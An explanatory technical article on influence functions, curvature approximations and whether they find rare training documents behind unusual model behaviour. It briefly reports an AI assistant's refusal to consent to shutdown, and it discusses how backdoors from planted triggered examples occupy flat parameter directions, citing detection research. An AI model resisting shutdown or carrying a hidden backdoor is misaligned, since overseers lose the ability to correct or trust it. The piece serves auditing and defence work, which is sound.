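# Do curvature approximations preserve the influence of rare training data?

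## Influence functions, curvature and rare training data

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular model output, called the *query*. One tool for this is the *influence function*, which estimates, without retraining, how the query would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight. Influence functions come from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought them to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

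A language model may behave well on thousands of prompts and badly on an unusual one because of a handful of documents in its training corpus. An auditor would want to find and read those documents. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) ran such searches on models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence they found was a science fiction passage in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query.

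Grosse and colleagues made the search feasible by replacing the matrix in the theory with an approximation that takes far less computation to invert. Such an approximation is fitted to averages over the training data, and the auditor's few documents are a tiny part of any average. Using it might therefore cause the search to miss the documents the auditor is looking for.

### From reweighted training to a score

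The derivation takes a few lines, here roughly as Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) give it in *Better Hessians Matter*. Training on $N$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$ picks the parameters $\theta^\star$, a list of $D$ numbers, that minimise the average loss:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta).$$

Now give one example $z_m$ some extra weight $\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon = -1$ takes the example out of the training set altogether. The best parameters become a function of $\epsilon$:

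$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \frac{\epsilon}{N} L(z_m, \theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, which gives the stationarity condition

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \frac{\epsilon}{N} \nabla L(z_m, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiate this with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon = 0$. The first term yields the *Hessian* $H = \nabla^2 J(\theta^\star)$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move. The second yields the gradient of the loss on $z_m$. Solving for the movement gives

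$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

Let $f(\theta)$ be whatever the auditor measures on the query, for example the loss on the offending completion. By the chain rule, removing $z_m$ changes $f$ by about $1/N$ times

$$\tau(z_m) = \nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

The influence score is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. If $f$ is a loss, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss, so the example helped the model produce the completion. Koh and Liang use the opposite sign because they track the effect of adding weight to the example.

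The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that this minimum is unique, and that the change in the data is small. None of these assumptions holds well for neural networks, even if $H$ is computed exactly.

### What the inverse Hessian does

The Hessian describes *curvature*: how fast the average loss rises as the parameters move away from $\theta^\star$ in a given direction. Picture a model with two parameters. Raising both together spoils many predictions, so the loss climbs steeply. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves most predictions nearly as they were. The loss surface is then a long, narrow valley that runs diagonally, and its Hessian might be

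$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by this matrix changes the direction of most vectors, but it keeps the direction of $(1, 1)$, which becomes $(100, 100)$, and of $(1, -1)$, which stays the same. These two directions are the *eigenvectors* of the matrix, and the scaling factors, 100 and 1, are their *eigenvalues*. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector, so the curvature is 100 across the valley and 1 along its floor. The inverse matrix has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 1/100 and 1.

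Take two training examples whose gradients both have length 1. The gradient of example A points across the valley and that of example B along the floor. Let the query gradient be $(1, 0)$, which lies equally in both directions. A plain dot product of gradients rates the two examples the same, at 0.71. With the inverse Hessian in between, A scores 0.0071 and B still scores 0.71. In general, if $q_k$ and $g_k$ are the parts of the query gradient and the training gradient that lie along the $k$-th eigenvector, and $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue, then

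$$\tau = \sum_k \frac{q_k \, g_k}{\lambda_k}.$$

The inverse Hessian magnifies the directions in which the average loss is flat. Koh and Liang describe it as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. Those points hold the parameters in place along directions where the loss curves sharply, but constrain them only weakly along flat directions, so a single example can move the parameters a long way there.

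The effect shows up even in simple models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked at one test image of a 7. When they left the inverse Hessian out of the formula, every training image of a 7 came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. In fact, many of the harmful images were 7s. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) computed influence scores for small image classifiers using only the directions whose estimated curvature exceeded a threshold, which they lowered in steps from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-5}$. The scores agreed markedly less well with actual retraining when they kept only the high-curvature directions, so the low-curvature directions contain much of the information needed to estimate influence.

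Errors of the same size also distort scores most where the eigenvalues are small. Suppose an approximation overstates both eigenvalues in the two-parameter example by 9, making them 109 and 10. The score of A falls only slightly, from 0.0071 to 0.0065, while the score of B falls to a tenth of its true value.

### Why nobody uses the exact matrix

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries and would take up some 60 petabytes at four bytes each. The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, state that building the matrix takes on the order of $N D^2$ operations for $N$ training examples and $D$ parameters, and that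 inverting it takes on the order of $D^3$.

To compute the score, though, an auditor needs only the vector $H^{-1} \nabla f$, known as the *inverse Hessian-vector product*, not the whole inverse. Because $H$ is symmetric, the auditor can compute this vector once for the query and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. Starting from the training gradients would require a separate inverse product for each example. In 2017 Koh and Liang approximated the vector with an iterative method that never forms $H$ explicitly. The method works, but it can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

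Even with that vector, a full search needs a gradient for every training example, which Wang and colleagues note amounts to a backward pass over the entire training set. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of their corpus and think they likely missed sequences more influential than the ones they report. An auditor can therefore miss a rare document because no one scored it, regardless of how curvature was approximated.

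The exact formula would still fail with more computing power. A large network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data equally well, so in some directions the loss does not rise, the eigenvalue is zero, and the formula divides by zero. Developers also tend to stop training before reaching a minimum. Some eigenvalues can then be negative, which reverses the sign of the influence along their directions. Hong and colleagues ran into near-singular matrices even with networks small enough for an exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 images of digits. To invert the matrix, they had to discard all directions with eigenvalues smaller than $10^{-4}$ in absolute value, which the inverse would have magnified most.

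Practitioners therefore replace the Hessian in steps. The *Gauss-Newton matrix* omits the curvature that comes from the network's non-linearity in its parameters, and it has no negative eigenvalues. They then drop the curvature between layers, which leaves one block per layer. K-FAC approximates each block as the product of two small *Kronecker factors*, one computed from activations and the other from gradients. EK-FAC adds an *eigenvalue correction*, which uses data to re-estimate the curvature along the eigenvectors of that product. Finally, *damping* adds a constant to every eigenvalue so that the matrix can be inverted safely. Each step can change the eigenvalues, the eigenvectors or both, and so change the influence scores.

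### Three senses of "rare"

People who ask whether influence functions can find rare data may have quite different things in mind.

Training data can be rare in the sense that there are few examples of it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text and tested them on 7,731 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Only 601 of these facts had both entities named in the same sentence at least ten times in the corpus. The researchers expected a model to have too little evidence to learn a fact with fewer than ten such sentences. They then took facts that a model knew after training on the full corpus but not after training without the supporting sentences, and tested whether influence functions could find those sentences. At best, about 35 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences named both entities.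 This measure is strict, since a sentence that names only Warsaw may well have helped, but 35 percent is still low for an auditor who reads only ten documents.

"Rare" can also mean making up a small share of the corpus, even if the count is large. Among a billion documents, a feature that occurs in one in a million still occurs in a thousand, which may be plenty for a model to learn from. Sindlinger and colleagues included one such pattern, the word order of questions like "Which girls ran?", which is infrequent in running text. The distinction matters here because the Hessian is an average over the training set, so the weight of a set of documents in it depends on their share of the corpus, even when there are many of them to find.

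The last sense of "rare" is a behaviour that is seldom triggered. The standard case is a *backdoor*, which a model learns from planted examples and shows only when a particular trigger is present. Those examples need not be rare in the training data. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests whether attribution methods can find the examples behind conditional backdoors in models of about eight billion parameters. In one test, a random ordering of the training examples has an average precision of 0.105. A random ordering scores about the share of examples being sought, so roughly one example in ten must have been a target, which makes the search far easier than finding five documents in a billion. The results of the same test also depend heavily on the choice of $f$. With no curvature correction, average precision was 0.095 when $f$ was the loss on the model's whole response and 0.296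 when it was the model's margin in favour of its answer.

A *rare group* is a small set of training examples that share a feature and jointly produce a behaviour seldom seen otherwise. The auditor's documents are probably rare in three ways: they are few, they make up a negligible share of the corpus, and they produce a behaviour that almost no prompt brings out. Success on test data that are rare in only one of these ways is weak evidence that a method would work on such a group.

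### Ranking and size of effect

An approximation might preserve the ranking of documents by influence, the size of their influence, or both. An auditor with time to read fifty documents needs the right ones near the top of the list, and the units of the score do not matter. Someone who wants to know whether deleting those documents would fix the model needs the size of the effect.

An approximation that halves every score gets the sizes wrong but preserves the ranking, while errors that vary by direction can change the ranking too. If the gradient of A in the two-parameter example is made twenty times as long, A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.71 with the correct eigenvalues, so B ranks first. With the eigenvalues of 109 and 10, A scores 0.13 and B scores only 0.071, so A ranks first. An auditor looking for B will never see it if a million examples like A rank above it.

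In simpler models, influence functions have ranked the effects of removing training data much more accurately than they have estimated the sizes of those effects. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regressions on five datasets and built 1,700 groups of training points for each dataset, with each group containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the data. They compared the predicted effect of removing each group with the actual effect after retraining. The rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predictions mostly underestimated the true effect, sometimes by a lot. Logistic regression doesn't require an approximation to the Hessian, so the underestimation comes from the first-order estimate itself. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples showing that the close correlation need not hold in general.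 Even their smallest groups made up one in 400 training examples, a large share compared with that of a backdoor in a web-scale corpus.

Theoretical work on TRAK shows a similar split. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced this attribution method in *TRAK*. It randomly projects gradients onto fewer dimensions to make them manageable. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that treating the network as linear in its parameters introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Projecting onto too few dimensions can destroy that separation. The proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most large networks.

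For language models, the evidence on size is less encouraging. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies have found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. An auditor who has found suspicious documents should therefore retrain without them before concluding that they were the cause.

### The linear datamodeling score

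Retraining is also how researchers grade attribution methods. The usual measure is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. It works as follows. Draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, each containing a fixed fraction of it, often half. Train a model on each subset and measure its output $f(S_j)$ on the query. Then predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

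$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big( \big[f(S_1), \dots, f(S_M)\big], \; \Big[\textstyle\sum_{z \in S_1} \tau(z), \dots, \sum_{z \in S_M} \tau(z)\Big] \Big).$$

A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets in exactly the right order, and a score of 0 means its ranking is no better than chance. Researchers usually average $f(S_j)$ over several random seeds, because two training runs on the same subset can produce different models. They then average the LDS over many queries.

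As a small example, suppose there are six training examples with influence scores of 5, 2, 1, 0, −1 and −3, and four subsets of three examples each. Let $f$ be the log-probability of the query's completion, which is the negative of the loss, so helpful examples increase it.

| Scores of the examples in the subset | Predicted (sum) | Log-probability after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 0 | 7 | −1.0 |
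| 5, 1, −3 | 3 | −1.6 |
| 2, 1, −1 | 2 | −1.4 |
| 0, −1, −3 | −4 | −2.5 |

The method ranks the best and worst subsets correctly but swaps the middle two, which gives an LDS of 0.8. Doubling all six scores would not change the LDS. The LDS tests the ranking of whole subsets, not the size of the scores or the ranking of single documents.

The measure takes a lot of compute. Hong and colleagues trained about 5,000 models for each setting they tested, which is one reason they used tiny networks. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used 400 retrained models and 50 queries to evaluate four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run without inverting a curvature matrix, reached an LDS of 0.983. SOURCE, which approximates that computation from a few checkpoints, reached 0.387. Influence functions with EK-FAC reached 0.257,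 and TrackStar, an influence method that also compresses the gradients, reached 0.184.

We can't attribute the whole gap between 0.983 and 0.257 to bad curvature, because EK-FAC influence functions also depend on the assumptions behind the derivation, mainly that training has settled at a unique minimum, and MAGIC does not. The queries were also ordinary passages of test text, so the figures don't show how well any of the four methods would work on a rare group.

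## Where rare data shows up in a model's curvature

The Hessian in the influence formula belongs to an average loss, so it splits into contributions from different parts of the training data. If group $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the average loss on that group alone, then

$$H = \sum_k \pi_k H_k.$$

A rare group of training examples contributes only a small share of the curvature in parameter directions that the rest of the data also depends on, but it contributes all of the curvature, though still a small amount, in any direction that only the group depends on. In some linear models, algebra shows whether such directions exist, but in large networks this has to be tested empirically.

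### Frequency and curvature in linear models

The algebra comes from research on optimisers. Language models train much faster with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, than with plain gradient descent. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, traced much of the gap to words that seldom occur. Their simplest illustration gives each of $c$ classes its own parameters $w_k$ and the same bowl-shaped loss, and weights the losses by class frequency:

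$$J(w_1, \dots, w_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{c} \pi_k \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\|w_k\|^2.$$

Alone, each bowl has a curvature of 1. In the weighted sum, the curvature for class $k$ is $\pi_k$, so the Hessian is a diagonal matrix of class frequencies. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ multiplies $w_k$ by $1 - \alpha\pi_k$ at each step. With $\alpha = 10$, the weight for a class with a share of 0.1 reaches its minimum in one step, while the weight for a class with a share of 0.0001 covers a thousandth of the distance. A much larger step size would make the frequent class's weight diverge.

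*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) derives the same Hessian for a model of actual text. A linear bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone, using a matrix with a separate row of weights for each current token. The model is trained on squared error. Let $X$ be the matrix that has a row for each of the $n$ positions in the text, with a 1 in the column of the current token and 0 elsewhere. The Hessian is then $X^\top X / n$, repeated for each possible next token. Because each row of $X$ contains a single 1, $X^\top X$ is diagonal, and its diagonal entries count how often each token occurs. Dividing these counts by $n$ gives the token frequencies, which are the eigenvalues of the Hessian whether or not the model predicts well.

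Token frequencies in text roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the $k$-th most frequent token has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the most frequent would make up about 9 percent of the text and the rarest about three in a million, so the curvature would vary by a factor of 30,000.

Language models use a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and they train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. For a linear softmax model, an example with input $x$ adds

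$$p_k(1 - p_k)\, x x^\top$$

to the curvature of the parameters of class $k$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to that class. Class frequency does not appear in this expression. At the start of training the model gives every class a probability of $1/c$, so rare and frequent classes have the same curvature. The link to frequency arises during training. Once the model assigns most examples to their correct classes, $p_k$ is close to zero for examples of other classes, and nearly all the curvature for class $k$ comes from its own examples. Kunstner and colleagues prove that the Hessian block for class $k$ is then

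$$\nabla^2_{w_k} J = p(1 - p)\, \pi_k\, \bar{H}^k + O(1/c),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $\bar{H}^k$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the examples of class $k$.

The proof assumes that $p$ is the same for all examples of the class and well above chance, and that the model gives class $k$ roughly chance probability or less on examples of other classes. It also requires the class to be considerably more frequent than $1/c$. Below that frequency, the small probabilities that the model gives to class $k$ on all the other examples can add as much curvature as the class's own examples. In the experiments, the pattern appeared with more than about a thousand classes, and the blocks linking two different classes were orders of magnitude smaller than the blocks on the diagonal. Kunstner and colleagues also found parameter settings with the opposite pattern, so proportionality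 to frequency results from successful training and is not a general property of the loss.

The factor $p(1-p)$ matters for data that a model has learned thoroughly. It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the curvature of a memorised class can be far smaller than its frequency suggests. The gradients also shrink, each by a factor of $1 - p$. If $n_k$ is the number of examples in the class and $f$ is the loss on a similar query, the effect of removing one example scales as $(1-p)/(p\,n_k)$. If $f$ is instead the raw score for the class, the effect scales as $1/(p\,n_k)$ and does not vanish as the model grows confident. In both cases, the effect depends on the number of examples in the class rather than on the class's frequency.

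Each class has its own row of parameters in the last layer of a network, but a set of documents that share a topic or a trigger phrase does not, so it is less obvious that such a set has its own direction. In *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance*, Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer (2025) compared the gradients of 520 examples in a linear softmax model. Gradients from the same class pointed in similar directions, while those from different classes tended to be orthogonal. Kunstner and colleagues conjecture that something similar could happen inside deep networks, for instance if a filter responds to a feature that only some images contain.

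### A rare group of 250 documents

Suppose that 250 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000 form a rare group, and that along one direction in parameter space, the loss on each of these 250 has a curvature of 1 while the loss on every other document is flat. The average curvature along that direction is then $250 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.00025$.

Now take one document from the group and a query that brings out the group's behaviour, and let both gradients have length 1 along this direction. The influence score is $1/0.00025 = 4{,}000$. Removing the document changes the query by the score divided by the number of documents, which is 0.004, or 1/250. More generally, for a group of $m$ documents with a curvature of $h$ each, the effect of removing one is

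$$\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{q\,g}{m h / N} = \frac{q\,g}{m h}.$$

The corpus size $N$ cancels. A thousand times as many unrelated documents would make the direction a thousand times flatter and the score a thousand times higher, but would leave the effect as it was:

| Direction | Documents in corpus | Average curvature | Influence score | Effect of removing one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by 250 documents | 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 4,000 | 0.004 |
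| Used by 250 documents | 1,000,000,000 | 0.00000025 | 4,000,000 | 0.004 |
| Used by all documents | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |

We can check this against actual retraining in the linear bigram model. Its best weight from one token to another is the fraction of times the second follows the first. Suppose a token occurs 250 times in a corpus and "of" follows it 100 times, which gives a weight of 0.4. Deleting one of those 100 cases and retraining changes the weight to 99/249, a drop of 0.00241. In the influence formula, the gradient for the deleted case is $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$ and the curvature is $250/N$, so the predicted drop is $0.6/250 = 0.0024$. Neither figure depends on the length of the corpus.

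The exact inverse therefore cancels the rarity of the group. An approximation must get a very small eigenvalue right to do the same. If it overstates the eigenvalue by 0.001, the estimated curvature is 0.00125 instead of 0.00025, and the score falls from 4,000 to 800. In the corpus of a billion documents, the same error cuts the score from 4,000,000 to about 1,000. As the corpus grows, the true effect stays the same, but the largest error that still gives an accurate score shrinks in proportion to the group's share.

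Getting the direction slightly wrong does similar damage. If the direction is one degree away from the group's, tilted towards one with a curvature of 1, the average curvature along it is about 0.00055. That is more than twice the correct value, even when the curvature is measured exactly.

The assumption that all other documents are flat along the group's direction is an idealisation. If they had an average curvature of just 0.001 there, the total would be about 0.00125, and the true effect of removing one document would be only about 1/1,250. A low score would then be correct, because the other documents would hold the parameters in place. The estimate alone cannot show whether a low influence comes from curvature that the approximation wrongly added or from the group sharing its direction with more common data.

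### Single images with large effects

Removing a training example that has few others like it should strongly affect the model's output on matching queries. Retraining experiments had shown such effects in image classifiers by 2020, without using any curvature matrix. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, each on a random 70 percent of the training images. They measured a training image's influence on a test image by comparing how often models trained with and without the training image classified the test image correctly.

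Feldman and Zhang looked for training images that models had to memorise and that also raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. On ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images, involving 1,462 different test images. For 1,298 of those test images, only one of the more than a million training images had an effect that large.

The effects were also mostly confined to a small set of test images. When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100 and retrained, accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 points, and the affected images accounted for 2.38 of those. One would expect this pattern if the removed images had directions that few other images shared.

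The pairs are selected for their large effects and involve under 3 percent of ImageNet's test images, so the experiment does not show that a typical rare image matters this much. The strongest effects nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session.

Another experiment by Feldman and Zhang limits how far the linear results carry over. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only the last layer on random subsets. By this measure, only 38 training images counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorisation had already taken place in the earlier layers. An influence estimate that uses only the last layer's curvature would probably miss most of it, even with accurate eigenvalues.

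### Memorised text in a language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for language models in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They studied OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. Using K-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation, they estimated the curvature of weight matrices from about 20 million tokens of text and sorted the directions from sharpest to flattest. They then compared how strongly these directions responded to passages the model can recite and to ordinary text. In layer 22, the flattest half responded 23.1 percent more strongly to memorised text on average, while the sharpest tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to ordinary text. Across the bands in between, the relative response to ordinary text increased with sharpness.

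Next, they removed the flat directions from three late layers, keeping only the sharpest directions that together made up 60 percent of the estimated curvature. Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9 percent of the memorised test passages word for word, producing 48 tokens from a 64-token prompt, but afterwards it could continue only 3.4 percent. It retained more of the famous historical quotations, 16.1 percent of which it could still continue. The edit also did some general damage. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 19.04 to 22.84 on ordinary passages.

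The drop in recitation is weaker evidence for the role of curvature than it looks. Merullo and colleagues also tried discarding the smallest components of the weight matrices by singular value decomposition, which uses no curvature, and recitation fell to 3.0 percent. Curvature made more of a difference in an image classifier they trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. Both edits cut the share of random labels that the classifier reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 percent. But the classifier gave the correct label for 66.5 percent of those images after the curvature-based edit, compared with 58.9 percent after the singular value edit, and it was also more accurate on new images.

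The results on factual knowledge are closer to the auditor's problem. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited language model on 26 kinds of facts, such as which city is a country's largest. Accuracy on the most common kinds changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the rarest, such as who runs a company, fell by up to 78 percent relative to the original model. That fits the idea that rare facts depend on flat directions. However, the ordering by frequency is only rough. They ranked the kinds of facts by how readily an earlier OLMo model, trained on a different corpus, had formed a linear representation of each. This tends to correlate with frequency but is not a direct count.

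Low curvature is not a reliable sign of rare data, either. The edited model's performance on arithmetic fell to between 66 and 74 percent of its original level, a larger drop than on most questions about facts, even though sums are not rare in a training corpus. On one word problem, it wrote out the same reasoning as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its sums, or that precise calculation may need directions that little else uses. Text that a model can recite is not necessarily rare either, since some of it may appear many times in the training data.

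For influence functions, the main limitation is that the edit depends only on the order of the directions. The edit removes a flat direction whether its curvature is 0.00025 or 0.0025, but the influence score differs by a factor of ten. Merullo and colleagues warn that their smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable, which they say does not affect the edit but might affect other analyses. Their sample was also small for this purpose, with twenty million tokens in about 39,000 sequences of 512 tokens. A group with the same share as the 250 documents would supply about ten of these sequences, and a group with a share of one in a million would most likely supply none.

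### Sharp for one group, flat on average

Many earlier studies found that memorised examples have *high* curvature. If a model has stored an example exactly, a small change to the relevant weights sharply increases the loss on that example. Merullo and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by distinguishing the curvature of a single example from that of the average. Each memorised example has high curvature in a different direction, while mechanisms that many examples share repeatedly produce curvature in the same directions.

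Suppose that one document in a corpus of a million has a curvature of 100 along a direction where the others have none, and that every document has a curvature of 1 along a shared direction. Averaged over the corpus, the curvature is 0.0001 along the first direction and 1 along the shared one. The average is therefore ten thousand times flatter along the first direction than along the shared one, even though that document's own curvature is a hundred times sharper there.

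Averaging dilutes such individual directions. Merullo and colleagues write that they "largely cancel in the average", but no example contributes negative curvature to the matrix that K-FAC approximates, so nothing can cancel. The difference matters to an auditor because an exact inverse can undo dilution but could not recover a cancelled contribution.

The same distinction explains a result that seems to contradict the link between rarity and flatness. In *Escaping Saddle Points for Effective Generalization on Class-Imbalanced Data* (2022), Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues trained image classifiers on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes and computed a separate Hessian for each class. The largest eigenvalue was much higher for a class with 83 images than for one with 5,000. The small class's Hessian also had many negative eigenvalues, a sign that training had ended at a saddle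 point for that class rather than a minimum.

These are properties of $H_k$, but influence functions invert the average, $\sum_k \pi_k H_k$. The larger class has about 60 times as many images, so the smaller one would have to be about 60 times as sharp to contribute equally. Rangwani and colleagues found that the spectrum of the average loss looked like that of the large class and did not show the saddle. A rare class can therefore be sharp and still contribute little to the average.

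In *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026), Bolshim and Kugaevskikh tested whether changing a class's weight in the average loss changes the curvature measured on that class alone. They took ten classifiers trained on equal shares of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, on fixed images of a single class. They then continued training the output layer for 60 steps with that class's share raised from 10 to 19 percent. This nearly doubled the class's weight in the average loss, but its own trace fell by only 0.152 percent on average. When they lowered the share to 1 percent instead, the trace rose by 0.071 percent.

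Over a short period, then, a change in frequency affects the average Hessian almost entirely through the weight $\pi_k$. The experiment involved only the output layer and a brief change to models that were already confident. Full training on unequal classes can also alter $H_k$, as can the training method. *Focal-SAM* (2025) compares several versions of an optimiser designed to find flat minima. A version that applies the flattening only to rare classes generally made those classes flatter but typically made the frequent classes sharper. Treating curvature as proportional to frequency is therefore a useful first estimate, and variation in $H_k$ is the main source of error.

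### A backdoor in flat directions

A backdoor must preserve a model's normal behaviour, or ordinary testing would expose it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue that it must therefore lie mostly in directions where parameters can change without affecting predictions on clean data. They developed the argument to support a backdoor detection method, and tested it on a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian.

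The network had about 12,500 parameters and classified images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Keenan and colleagues first trained it on clean images. They then trained it further after blending a faint noise pattern into 2 percent of the images and labelling those images as zeros. Afterwards, it classified 93.5 percent of clean images correctly and 97.6 percent of images with the pattern as zeros. They could subtract the weights before this further training from the weights after it to see which directions this learned response, the backdoor, occupied.

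For clean images, the 208 eigenvectors of the Hessian with the highest curvature accounted for 90 percent of the gradients' squared length. For images with the trigger, it took 1,605 eigenvectors to reach the same share. The change in the weights also lay largely in flat directions, where curvature is low. The gradients of triggered images pointed the same way as those of trusted clean images less often than the gradients of other clean images did.

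"Flat" is relative here, since 1,605 directions are only about the sharpest 13 percent of the total. The gradients of triggered images spread well beyond the directions where the gradients of clean images are concentrated, but they do not lie mainly in the flattest directions.

Keenan and colleagues also computed their Hessian from the loss on trusted data, without any triggered images. They therefore measured how little the clean data constrain the backdoor, which corresponds to the assumption that the loss on the other documents is flat along the rare group's direction. In the Hessian of the full training loss, the triggered images would add curvature weighted by their 2 percent share. The 250 documents have a share of 0.025 percent, eighty times smaller. Keenan and colleagues caution that larger models may have different properties, and a network with 12,500 parameters has much less room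 for separate directions than a language model with billions.

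## The Gauss-Newton approximation

A network's parameters determine its output on a training example, and the loss function compares that output with the correct label. The Hessian of the loss includes the curvature of both the network and the loss function, while the Gauss-Newton matrix includes only the curvature of the loss function. How this omission affects a rare example depends heavily on how well the model has learned it.

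### Two parts of the Hessian

Let $u_i(\theta)$ be the network's outputs on example $i$, which for a classifier or language model are the raw scores before the softmax. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss on that example as $U_i^\top e_i$. Here $U_i$ is the *output Jacobian*, which contains the slope of every output with respect to every parameter, and $e_i$ contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For cross-entropy, $e_i$ is the prediction error: the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Differentiating again with the product rule and averaging over the training set gives

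$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i U_i^\top \Lambda_i\, U_i}_{G} \; + \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k e_{ik}\, \nabla^2 u_{ik}}_{R}.$$

The matrix $\Lambda_i$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. It equals 1 for half the squared error of a single output, and $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ for a softmax with probabilities $p$. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The *residual term* $R$ multiplies each prediction error by the second derivative of the corresponding output.

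Immer (2020) points out in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* that $G$ is the exact Hessian of a linearised network, whose outputs change in proportion to changes in the parameters. An influence score computed with $G$ therefore estimates how that linearised network would respond to a change in the data.

A network with two weights shows how much can change. Let the output be $u = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and sets negative ones to zero. With $x = w_1 = w_2 = 1$ the output is 1. If the target is 4 and the loss is half the squared error, the prediction error is −3, and

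$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -3 \\ -3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Along $(1, 1)$, $G$ gives a curvature of 2, but the true curvature is −1. Along $(1, -1)$, $G$ gives 0, but the true curvature is 3. If the target were 1, the error would be zero and $G$ would equal the Hessian.

### When the residual term vanishes

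The usual justification for dropping $R$ is that a trained network fits its data. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the difference between $H$ and $G$ using the total size of the prediction errors and the largest curvature of any output. The bound covers the whole matrix, so it guarantees little about a rare group. The 250 documents of the previous section had an average curvature of 0.00025 along their direction, and an error in the matrix would have to be well below that to preserve their influence. A language model cannot get its average prediction error nearly that low, because the next word of ordinary text is often unpredictable.

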